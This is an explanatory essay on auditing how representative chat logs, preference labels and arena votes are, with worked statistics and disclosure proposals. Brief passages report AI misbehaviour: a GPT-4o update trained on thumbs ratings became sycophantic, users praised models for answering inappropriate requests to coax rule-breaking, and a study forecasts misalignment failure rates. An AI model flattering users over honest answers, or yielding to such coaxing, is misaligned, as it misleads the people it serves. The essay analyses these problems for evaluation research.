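To find which tasks a log over-represents, an auditor needs a reference sample and has to apply the same classifier to both, because different classifiers can disagree widely. Zhao and colleagues ran one on 1,000 English WildChat conversations and put coding at 6.7%, although they had expected many coding questions from their IT-minded users. Hicke and Tomlinson used another classifier on the later WildChat release and put programming at 14.5% among light users. These figures don't show that programming's share doubled, because the classifier, the release and the group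 of users all differ.

In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) sorted the 37,845 WildChat-4.8M conversations from Australian addresses into the categories from OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, then compared the results with OpenAI's published global shares. The Australian conversations were more often about work. But the two datasets differ in product as well as country, so either could explain the result. Sorting WildChat's non-Australian conversations in the same way would help separate the two explanations. Translation was the most common detailed topic, and it is also one of the tasks that Hicke and Tomlinson found in the automated traffic.

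The best reference for a product's current users is a random sample of those users, which normally only the company has. Outsiders can ask people to donate their chat histories. European data-protection law gives people the right to a copy of their data, and Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories and share them. Their conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for 300 of WildChat's most persistent users. Tests built from WildChat will thus contain few of the long conversations in which a model has to use information given much earlier.

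Donated chat histories have their own skew. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded light users. Of the 300 donors, 61% were men, half lived in the United States, and four people were 65 or older.

Surveys reach more people, but people's reports of their own chatbot use are unreliable. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people how often they turned to a chatbot for judgements and decisions on personal questions, then checked their donated chat histories and found that they had underestimated it. Surveys are therefore better for learning who uses a chatbot than what they do with it.

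### WildChat and ordinary Copilot users

Hicke and Tomlinson made the most informative comparison so far, between WildChat-4.8M and Microsoft's private data from Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. They selected people who used Copilot's English-language interface from April to September 2024 and had not appeared in the previous three months, so most were probably new users.

A simple random sample would have contained mostly people who came once or twice, so the researchers drew a stratified sample: they grouped users by number of active days and sampled each group separately to get enough people in each. They took about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49 and about 250 more who were active for longer, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned each conversation one of nine intents, such as looking up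 a fact or generating text, and one of 30 domains, such as travel. The researchers averaged each person's results before averaging across people, so that those who wrote more did not have more influence on the results.

The table gives percentages for some of the domains. Light users were active on 1 to 10 days and heavy users on 26 or more. Almost all WildChat users are light by this definition.

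| Domain | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Home and car | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A test set of 1,000 conversations with WildChat's mix of topics would have about 12 on homes and cars and 6 on travel. With the mix of light Copilot users, it would have 49 on homes and cars and 32 on travel. WildChat is closer to Copilot's heavy users than to its light users in most rows, but not in health.

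To compare whole mixes instead of single rows, Hicke and Tomlinson use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the shares of category $i$ in the two logs, and let $m_i$ be the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the two logs have the same mix of categories and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no category in common. It measures how much knowing a conversation's category helps you guess which log it came from, when either log is equally likely. With only two categories, programming (5.1% against 14.5%) and everything else, the divergence is 0.013, so knowing one conversation's category helps little.

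The paper gives a divergence between WildChat and light Copilot users of 0.34 for intents and 0.28 for domains. For heavy users, the figures are 0.26 and 0.19. These are probably square roots of the quantity above, which some software reports by default. Applying the formula to the paper's 30 domain shares for light users gives 0.085, whose square root is 0.29, close to the published 0.28. The order is the same either way, but the published numbers are directly comparable with another study's divergences only if both use the same version.

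Based on the same shares, about 32% of WildChat's mix would have to move to other domains to match that of light Copilot users, and about 24% to match that of heavy users. The largest single difference is creative writing, which is more common in WildChat and accounts for 43% of the 0.085.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same Copilot users over six months and found that their behavior changed little. Future heavy users already behaved differently early on, and the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within a person. A log of heavy use is therefore unlikely to show what light users will want later. Comparing newcomers with long-standing users could not have established this, because dissatisfied users may have left. Copilot's overall mix of use did shift, mainly because the people who arrived later had different habits.

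The study has several limits:

- Copilot is itself an unusual reference. People came to it through a search engine, and at the start of the period 62% of tasks were simple factual look-ups. Part of the distance between the two logs is therefore due to Bing, and light users of ChatGPT might be closer to WildChat.
- The sample covers one English-language interface in 2024.
- The classifier makes mistakes. Earlier researchers had tested similar instructions on GPT-4, and its agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 for intent and 0.70 for domain.
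- For WildChat, the researchers had only IP addresses to identify people. They also left templates in, relying on a cut-off at September 2024 to avoid the worst of the automated traffic.
- The study also found that heavy Copilot users complete more of their tasks, but the two researchers agreed on only 62% of labels when they checked what "completed" meant. The classifier often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had only said hello.

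The sampling might also understate the difference. Most light users are active on very few days, but the sampled light group has as many people with ten active days as with one. If people active on only one day are even less like WildChat's users, the true distance is larger than the published one.

### How much of LMSYS-Chat-1M is in English

Language is easier to audit than task, because the file already has a language tag for every conversation. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, drew 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that 458 (76.3%) were in English. They compare this with English speakers' share of internet users, which they put at 25.9% and attribute to the International Telecommunication Union. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each.

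The sample's estimate that 76.3% of conversations are in English is sound. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 English conversations in the whole file, or 77.7%, and the difference is within the sampling error of about 1.7 points. The share could be counted without a sample, but the sample let Zahra and colleagues examine the prompts more closely.

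The gap is harder to interpret. Internet users are a sensible reference if the target population is the online public, but not if it is the people who used chatbots in 2023. People also do not always write prompts in their own language. A Hindi speaker may have typed in English because the models of 2023 answered better in it, in which case the log would under-represent Hindi even if it included many Hindi speakers. Part of the skew comes from the site itself, since only 53% of messages in WildChat were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian, according to Zhao and colleagues.

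The data can't support Zahra and colleagues' conclusion that the arena now ranks what English-speaking early adopters prefer. The conversations date from April to August 2023, many came from people chatting with a single model, and the file contains no votes. Finding out who votes in today's arenas would require current data.

### WildChat predicted failures in ChatGPT anyway

The strongest evidence against this concern comes from OpenAI. If WildChat were very unrepresentative, tests built on it should predict little about how models behave with real users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They applied OpenAI's method for forecasting a model's behaviour before release to about 100,000 random WildChat conversations. Five recent OpenAI models wrote new final answers, and a judge model counted 19 kinds of failure, such as hateful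 content or invented facts. They then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT's own traffic, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

They again measure error as a factor, in either direction. The results come in several forms, and it's easy to confuse them:

- The average error was roughly threefold for three of the models. In the longer paper, Williams and colleagues put it at 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent ChatGPT logs.
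- The range was much wider than the average. 95% of predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the truth, which is a factor of 11. That is 1.86 times the error from OpenAI's own logs.
- When asked which of two models would fail less often, the WildChat test was right 63.9% of the time. A coin would be right 50% of the time.
- Six of the categories are connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out many steps by itself. Their errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

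The last figure seems hard to reconcile with the second. An error factor cannot be below 1, so errors 37 times as large must average at least 37, yet only 5% of all predictions were off by more than a factor of 11. If both figures describe the same predictions, a few very large errors must account for most of the 37. Sheahan and Carroll also used a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events, and it too was significantly worse for the agentic categories, so the problem is real even if its size is uncertain. WildChat's conversations are short and mostly from 2023 and early 2024, when few people could have asked a chatbot to do agentic work.

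For ordinary conversation, a threefold error is impressive given that the prompts were two to three years old. An outside evaluator can use WildChat, a free public file, to tell whether a failure happens once in a thousand answers or once in a hundred thousand. It is less clear that this works for other companies' models. Williams and colleagues point out that WildChat consists of old conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may suit those models' successors best.

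This is consistent with the Copilot comparison. Suppose a failure occurs only in programming conversations, which make up 14.5% of WildChat but 5.1% of light Copilot users' conversations. Using WildChat to estimate how often those users encounter the failure would overestimate its frequency by a factor of 2.8, which is about the average error in OpenAI's test. If the failure is equally common in all domains, the wrong mix causes no error. A test with an average error this large can succeed even when the mix of tasks is badly off. OpenAI's test also measures how often models misbehave, not which tasks people need, so it is no reason to copy WildChat's mix in a benchmark.

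Even representative conversations can produce inaccurate forecasts if the test setup differs from the real product. When Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from OpenAI's own recent logs, this difference was the main cause of their largest error, a 21-fold error in how often the model would use web search as a calculator. They estimate that with a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. On average, the forecast also did no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one. OpenAI can use that assumption, but outsiders can't because they don't know how often the old model failed.

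All these tests check predictions against data from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use it. They compare one group of users with another, so they provide no evidence about people who don't use chatbots. Suppose that WildChat predicts 30 failures per 100,000 answers and ChatGPT's logs also show 30, but the questions non-users would ask lead to 300 (an invented figure). The prediction would pass OpenAI's test. But since 49% of adults use chatbots, the rate for all adults, if everyone asked the same number of questions, would be 0.49 × 30 + 0.51 × 300, or about 168, which is 5.6 times the prediction.

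## Checking who supplied the preference labels

Preference labels determine which answers count as good, and the people who supply them may be entirely different from the people whose requests appear in the chat log. InstructGPT's prompts, for example, came largely from OpenAI's customers, but 40 contractors ranked the answers. A developer who corrects the mix of tasks in a log can therefore still train a model on the preferences of a small and unusual group.

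Most labels come from hired raters, crowdworkers, volunteers, arena voters, or users who press a feedback button. For each source, an auditor needs to know who took part, what the developer asked them, and what is on record about them.

### Hired raters

Some well-known label datasets rely on very few people. According to Ziems and colleagues, Peking University hired 28 annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences between pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained a small group of contractors for HH-RLHF, a similar dataset. If the 28 annotators shared the work equally, replacing three of them would change who supplied more than a tenth of the labels.

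A small pool has advantages too, because the employer can train its raters, check their work and ask them about themselves. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its chatbot Sparrow, includes tables of the raters' age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and sexual orientation. All lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. Of these raters, 54% were women, 81% were white and 61% were between 25 and 44, while only 3% were 65 or older.

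Readers can use these tables to work out whose preferences the labels can represent. Sparrow's labels can't represent people who use English as a second language, because DeepMind's pool of raters contained none. The pool did include older people, but 100 raters with the same age mix would include only about three, too few to show whether their preferences differ from everyone else's.

The employer's instructions also affect the labels. Ziems and colleagues point out that managers and clients often decide which values annotators should prioritise. A hired rater's label therefore reflects both the rater's taste and the instructions, and anyone who hasn't seen the instructions can't separate the two.

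### Crowdworkers

Researchers without their own raters often recruit through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in online studies. In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran a study there with 500 US participants and found that fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot.

They set this against the 66% of Americans in Pew's 2025 survey who had never used ChatGPT. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Pew's figure covers only ChatGPT. Pew's later finding that 51% of adults never use any chatbot is a better benchmark, though it measures current use and the Prolific figure measures whether people have ever used one. Even so, a random sample of 500 American adults would include about 255 non-users, about ten times as many as the Prolific sample, which had fewer than 25.

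The non-users on Prolific are probably also unusual, because they earn money by completing tasks on a website. A person who gave up on finding a dentist because of the online booking forms is unlikely to be on Prolific. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving non-adopters' labels more weight, but with a pool like this, that would mostly amplify the labels of non-users who are comfortable with computers.

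Recruiting by age and gender doesn't remove every skew. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) recruited Americans on Prolific to match the adult population on age, gender and political party. The table compares the percentages in the sample and the population for age and for some characteristics the study didn't try to match.

| Characteristic | US adults | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over (matched) | 37 | 35 |
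| White | 58 | 69 |
| Hispanic | 19 | 6 |
| Protestant | 46 | 31 |
| Middle school or less | 10 | 1 |
| Master's degree, doctorate or equivalent | 13 | 17 |

The participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public. This matters for preference labels because people who like AI may be more forgiving of its answers. Two other datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, deliberately recruited raters from several countries, but they too used online panels.

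### Volunteers, and a figure with a weak source

Ziems and colleagues write that more than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset of ranked answers, and that 89.1% of these annotators identified as male, with a median age of 26. The gender and age figures come from the dataset's own paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), which drew them from an online form announced on Discord, a chat service. Only 270 people, or about 2% of the volunteers, filled it in.

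The figures therefore describe 270 respondents, although Kilcher and colleagues apply them to "the annotators" when discussing the dataset's limitations. They acknowledge that the form favoured people who used Discord and were active at the time. Because respondents chose whether to answer, we can't use the four-point margin of error for a random sample of this size to infer that at least 85% of the volunteers were probably men. The volunteers were very likely mostly male, since the project grew out of the open-source machine-learning community, but the survey can't establish that the share was 89.1%.

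The two papers also differ on which languages are most common. Ziems and colleagues list German second, with 20%. Kilcher and colleagues write that English and Spanish dominate, and that Spanish is so common because prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicised the project. Auditors should check the dataset paper or, better still, count the records themselves.

A few heavy contributors supplied a large part of the dataset, so even complete demographic data on the volunteers would not show whose preferences it contains. If women were 11% of the volunteers but each ranked answers half as often as men did, they would have produced about 6% of the rankings.

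Under OpenAssistant's public guidelines, volunteers had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, penalise answers that lacked adequate warnings, and ignore their personal beliefs. Several people ranked each set of answers, and software merged their rankings. To the extent that volunteers followed the guidelines, the labels depend less on the tastes of young men on Discord and more on those of whoever wrote the guidelines.

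### Arena voters

The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors can choose one of the two answers, or vote for a tie or "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founders expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, like those who supplied LMSYS-Chat-1M. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, adds engineers and technically engaged early adopters to that list.

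These descriptions of voters are not based on counts. The public record of votes from 2023 and 2024 contains the models, the vote, the time, the prompt's language and some features of the text, but identifies voters only by a scrambled network address. The 2025 data that Caoui used identify voters only within a session, so nobody can tell whether votes on different days came from the same person.

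The prompts give some indirect evidence about the voters. Caoui sorted the English-language comparisons by topic and found that mathematics and coding made up 25% of them in the summer of 2024 and 17% between April and July 2025. ChatGPT's share fell from 12% to 5%. When Caoui estimated how much consumers gain from better models, he therefore adjusted the arena's prompts to match ChatGPT's mix. This adjustment doesn't change who voted, so programmers' preferences could still be overrepresented in the votes on other topics, such as recipes.

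Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address on the same pair, so new voters can't fully explain the rise. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so voters became harder to please without changing which models they preferred.

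A developer can thus combine comparisons from different years more safely than verdicts that an answer is bad. To correct the verdicts for drift, it can have people judge the same unchanged models or answers in every period. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. A thumbs-down is also a verdict on a single answer, so thumbs data probably need a similar correction.

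### An arena that cannot be weighted

The French government runs an arena called compar:IA to collect preferences in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that people submitted more than 600,000 prompts and cast more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the data are in French, compared with 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Visitors tick a consent box and write whatever they like. They can then react to individual messages or vote on the whole conversation.

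For speakers of French, compar:IA is a clear improvement on an arena that is mostly in English. But its operators don't ask for anyone's age, occupation, education or location, because they want to protect privacy and make it easy to take part. Statisticians therefore know each group's share of the population but not how it voted, so they can't weight the votes. The HUMAINE evaluation avoids this problem by recording its raters' demographics.

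Termignon and colleagues believe that compar:IA's users are unusually interested in AI and that promoting the site through schools and similar institutions adds to the skew. Science and education make up 32% of prompt topics. They expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for digital skills, which is five times the number of people who had visited by February. If the ranking then shifts, an outsider will struggle to tell how much of the change is due to the models and how much to the students.

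The site's openness probably skews the prompts too. As with WildChat, people know that others may read their conversations, so they are reluctant to paste in confidential work. The operators also remove conversations in which software detects personal data, about 5% of the total, from the openly published data, and they restrict the raw data to research. Questions about a user's own illness or debts are more likely than most to be removed.

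Termignon and colleagues call the resulting ranking indicative rather than definitive. They are considering asking users optional questions, such as how familiar they are with AI. The answers would allow some comparison between groups, though users who answer may differ from those who don't.

### Which models and companies shape a ranking

An arena's ranking also depends on which models voters see. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used how often models appeared to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Chatbot Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. A company that receives more data sees more of what arena voters ask and like, and can train its next model to suit them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to the arena and thought one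 of them appeared too rarely.

Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the researchers had left out open-weight ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which account for 8.9%. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena explains the imbalance by saying that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of them.

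Singh and colleagues also found that increasing arena data from 0% to 70% of a model's training mix raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that a language model judges the answers. The objection is fair, and the size of the gain with human voters is unknown. But the experiment shows that training on arena data can greatly improve a model's performance on prompts like those that arena visitors write.

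Companies' choice of which scores to publish also matters. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and argued that companies could publish the best score and hide the rest. Arena calculated that after 50 such tests and 3,000 votes, the advantage is only about 11 points, enough to win 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. AI blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies did not address selective publication.

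Arena has since changed some of its practices. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had been dropped from the arena without notice, while only 47 were on an official list. Arena now publishes a list of every retired model under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Companies can still test several unreleased versions and receive the conversations, which they can use to improve their models.

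According to the same policy, Arena weights votes to correct for how often it shows each model. The weights can't correct for an imbalance among voters, because they contain no information about who the voters are.

### Users who press a feedback button

Feedback buttons cost little and reach people who would never visit an arena, but few users press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of Cider Chat, a chatbot for software developers. The 372 users in the sample had about 6,300 conversations and rated roughly 200 of the chatbot's 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 people gave them, and at least two thirds of the users never rated anything.

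When so few people click, small differences in who does can distort the result. Let $s$ be the share of answers that satisfy the user, $a$ the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and $b$ the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. The share of ratings that are positive is then

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that 80% of answers satisfy the user, and that users rate 0.4% of the answers that satisfy them and 1.2% of those that don't. Users then rate about 0.6% of all answers, as in Cider Chat, but only 57% of the ratings are positive. Now suppose that a second group is equally satisfied, but its unhappy users usually just close the window and rate only 0.2% of the answers that don't satisfy them. In this group, 89% of the ratings are positive. A developer who compared the two groups would conclude that the second is much better served,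 when its members only complain less.

There is little evidence on how people who click feedback buttons differ from other users. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 people about feedback features, in which 78 gave a reason for not submitting feedback. Of those 78, 34 (44%) either had not known about the option (27) or were unsure how to use it (7), while 21 lacked the time or interest. Button ratings are therefore likely to underrepresent beginners.

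Feedback that people write in the conversation is much more common. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that software found it in 454 of 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 485 of 1,000 from WildChat. These samples excluded everyone who left after a single answer. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for all conversations, so written feedback comes disproportionately from people who keep talking.

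Praise is also an imperfect sign of a good answer. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they saw that users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request, sometimes to encourage it to break more of its rules. A developer who used praise as a training reward would reinforce some of these answers.

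### What the thumbs signal rewarded in GPT-4o

OpenAI used such ratings to train its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI later wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, though it said the thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other evaluations and its trial with users looked good. None of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

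A second reward can change which answer wins even if the first reward stays the same. Suppose that an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on the thumbs reward, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{honest} = 1 - 0.7w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The honest reply scores higher as long as $w$ is below 0.4. At a weight of 0.3 it scores 0.79 and the other reply 0.69, while at 0.5 it scores 0.65 and the other 0.75. The numbers are invented, but they show why a signal that is harmless at a low weight can change a model's behaviour at a higher one.

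A more representative group of users might not have prevented this. If people of every age and education level enjoy agreement, labels from a perfectly balanced sample will favor it too. Part of the problem is what users are asked to judge, since someone who asks whether to quit his job clicks thumbs-up long before he knows whether the advice was good. To find out, a developer has to ask him later or have someone with relevant knowledge review the answer.

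### When it matters who the raters are

Suppose that a group makes up a share $s$ of the raters and a share $t$ of the target population. If its members prefer answer A with probability $p_1$ and everyone else does with probability $p_2$, the labels overstate the population's preference for A by

$$(s - t)(p_1 - p_2).$$

Suppose 55% of men and 40% of women prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one (these preferences are invented). In a pool that is 89% male, 53% prefer the blunt answer, so the reward model learns to favour it. But in a population that is half male, only 47.5% prefer it, so the gentle answer should have won. If 55% of men and 53% of women preferred the blunt answer, it would win in both the pool and the population, and the skew wouldn't change the result.

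The groups should rarely differ much on answers that someone can check. Men and women who know arithmetic will agree on whether a sum is right. When checking takes skill, a representative pool of labelers may even be worse than a skewed one. For example, Arena voters who write software for a living probably judge code better than a random sample of adults would.

Tone, values and personal advice are different, because there the developer wants to measure the rater's preference. Caoui's results support this distinction. He found that arena voters' tastes differed substantially, mainly over style, such as readability, length, tone and formatting. He also estimated that more capable models accounted for 71% of consumers' gains in coding between July 2024 and July 2025. Style mattered more in practical guidance, where by his estimate it accounted for 44% or 47% of the gain, depending on whether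 people choose a model for each question or stick with one company.

Arena voters liked complex language in answers about mathematics and coding but tended to dislike it in practical guidance. A reward model that learned one general style from a pool with many technical prompts could therefore make advice harder to read. Caoui suspects that these voters notice small differences in quality and formatting more than other people do, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public.

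### What a label dataset should disclose

A reader can't judge any of this unless the people who built the dataset explain where the labels came from. At a minimum, they should publish:

1. How they found the raters, what they paid them, and any requirements such as country or first language.
2. The number of raters and how the labels divide among them, including the share from the most active tenth.
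3. The raters' age, gender, education, country and languages, with the number who answered each question. "89.1% male (270 of about 13,500 volunteers answered)" would have prevented the confusion over OpenAssistant.
4. How often the raters use chatbots, since a pool can match the population on age and gender and still contain almost no non-users.
5. The exact instructions, the answer options, and the source of the prompts.
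6. The dates of the labels, because standards change even when the models don't.
7. For feedback buttons, how many answers users saw and how many they rated, broken down by group where the company has that information.
8. How they merged conflicting labels and which records they deleted.

Developers should also give each rater a random identifier, so that others can count people as well as labels. The main objection is privacy, since age, country and occupation together can reveal who someone is. Developers can reduce the risk by publishing broad age bands and merging very small groups. If individual records are still too risky to publish, they can publish totals for each group, which are enough to compare the pool with the target population.

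## Finding the tasks that logs and benchmarks leave out

An audit of logs and labels covers only the tasks that people have already brought to a chatbot. To find the others, a developer has to start with what people do all day and then check which of those tasks are missing from the data.

### Why a bigger log does not help

A task's share of a log depends on how often it comes up in people's lives and on how often they take it to a chatbot. Let $n_k$ be the number of times task $k$ comes up, and $a_k$ the share of those occasions on which someone asks a chatbot about it. The task's share of the log is

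$$\ell_k = \frac{n_k a_k}{\sum_j n_j a_j}.$$

Suppose that the people of a town have 1,000 letters to write in a month and 4,000 arrangements to make for the care of relatives. They ask a chatbot about 20% of the letters and 0.5% of the care arrangements. The log then holds 200 conversations about letters and 20 about care, so letters look ten times as common as care, although people had four times as many care arrangements to make. The log would look the same if the town had only 100 care arrangements and people asked about 20% of them, so a developer can't tell the two cases apart from the log alone. If people never ask about care, its share of the log is zero however large $n_k$ is.

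Software that groups similar conversations into topics has the same problem, because it can't create a topic for a task that nobody has asked about.

### Starting from an outside list

A developer can look for missing tasks in four steps:

1. Write a list of tasks from sources outside the log.
2. Estimate how much people in the target population need help with each task.
3. Sort the log's conversations and the benchmark's prompts into the same list, with a category for anything that doesn't fit.
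4. Mark the tasks with high need and few test prompts.

The list of tasks should draw on several sources because each has gaps. Interviews can bring up tasks the developer has never thought of, but they reach only a few people. Time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend a day, include unpaid work but give little detail about which parts are hard. Occupational lists such as O*NET are detailed but cover only paid jobs.

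Filtering a list can also create gaps. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) started with O*NET's 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. It kept only tasks that workers can finish on a computer and do more than once a month, in occupations that mainly use computers, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. The frequency rule makes sense for studying everyday work, but a similar rule for private life would drop the yearly tax return and the once-in-a-lifetime pension claim, which are hard partly because people do them rarely.

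The table below shows the remaining steps for a benchmark of 1,000 prompts. All its numbers are invented. "Need" is each task's share of the times people wanted help.

| Task | Need (%) | Share of log (%) | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters and emails | 15 | 35 | 400 |
| Programming | 3 | 25 | 350 |
| Looking up facts | 22 | 29 | 200 |
| Understanding benefits and insurance | 20 | 8 | 40 |
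| Booking appointments and filling in online forms | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Arranging care for a relative | 22 | 1 | 0 |

The last three rows make up 60% of need but only 5% of the benchmark's prompts. Suppose that a model succeeds on 90% of writing, programming and factual tasks but only 50% of the rest. Its benchmark score would be 88%, while its success rate weighted by need would be 66%. Redrawing the prompts to match the log would only lower the score to 86%.

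The developer only needs enough prompts in each row for a usable estimate, and the number doesn't have to be proportional to need. At a 50% success rate, ten prompts about appointments give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and 100 would reduce it to 5.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the tasks. If "caring for others" is a single row, 100 prompts about puppies would count as covering it.

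### What non-adopters told researchers

Zhou and colleagues used interviews to build such a list. In 15 pilot sessions, they learned that people who rarely or never use chatbots find it hard to imagine what they would use one for. Examples could give them ideas, but could also make them think those were the correct uses. So in the main study, the interviewers asked about tedious and difficult tasks in people's lives and demonstrated ChatGPT only at the end.

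They interviewed 23 people in nine US states in spring 2024. Nineteen were women, and 14 had never used a chatbot. One person had quit a nursing degree after years of discomfort with computers. Another had spent almost two years trying to find a dentist and blamed the clinics' scheduling websites. Someone else wanted advice from a person who understood pensions. A school worker wanted a tool that could combine pupils' timetables and find a time to see a mixed group.

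The researchers sorted the interviews by theme and found that ten of the 23 people had described unpaid organising and planning, and nine had described domestic work. Seven struggled with software, and five needed information that a search engine alone could not give them, for instance because the answer depended on their circumstances. By contrast, 16 said calculations or creative tasks gave them no trouble. A benchmark of mathematics problems would be a poor test of whether a model could help these people.

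In spring 2025, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 136 non-adopters and 94 adopters on Prolific, asking them to pick the three most important of ten kinds of task in their work or personal lives. Non-adopters were more than four times as likely as adopters to pick physical tasks, such as cleaning and cooking, and 60% more likely to pick caring for others. Adopters more often picked writing and reading, creative tasks and using technology.

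The difference in physical tasks is far too large to be due to chance. The caregiving difference is less certain. Its z-score is 2.35, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. Testing all ten tasks at the usual 5% level would produce an average of 0.5 false positives even if the groups had identical priorities.

The answers are also hard to interpret for chatbots, because a person who ranks cleaning among the most important tasks in her life may not want to discuss it with a computer. Zhou and colleagues argue that such work involves a lot of planning, which a model could help with, and the interviews support this, but the survey option was the physical labour itself rather than the planning.

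The technology result seems to conflict with the interviews. Several interviewees struggled with uploading tax documents and scheduling appointments online, which were the survey's examples of using technology, yet adopters ranked using technology as more important than non-adopters did. People who find online forms difficult may avoid them and so not think of them as important. When asked which tasks were most painful, adopters and non-adopters mostly gave similar answers. A developer should therefore ask about both importance and difficulty. The survey also included questions about how much more help people needed with each task and whether they would use an AI tool that was good at it, which are better for estimating need.

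The samples limit what these results can show:

- Everyone took part online, in English and in the United States. The researchers found interviewees through their own communities and spoke to each by video call, for an hour at most, so sensitive needs may not have come up.
- Only 38 of the 136 non-adopters had never used a chatbot. The other 98 used one every few months. Prolific has few non-users in any case.
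- The answers are stated priorities. Nobody observed what these people would ask a chatbot if they had one that worked well for them.
- To find out which needs researchers had neglected, Zhou and colleagues reviewed papers in the ACL Anthology, a collection of research on language processing. They didn't search a chat log, so some of the needs may be common in logs and missing only from benchmarks.

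The interviews are therefore useful for adding rows to a table like the one above, but filling in the need column would require a survey of a representative sample.

### A benchmark for making sense of a new situation

Zhou and colleagues also sketch a benchmark for a task they call sensemaking. In their example, a patient has surgery in a week and must change her daily routine until then to limit discomfort and the risk of injury. She doesn't know what she needs to know. The model would have to find medical information, help with logistics and teach her about her condition over several turns, adapting to her questions.

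Zhou and colleagues would check the model's facts, but they would also assess whether the user felt in control, understood the subject better and had learned strategies for similar problems. This is meant to measure what a person can do with the model's help, which matters most for people who struggle to use a good answer. For example, Zhou and colleagues mention that long answers can be a barrier for people who speak English as a second language.

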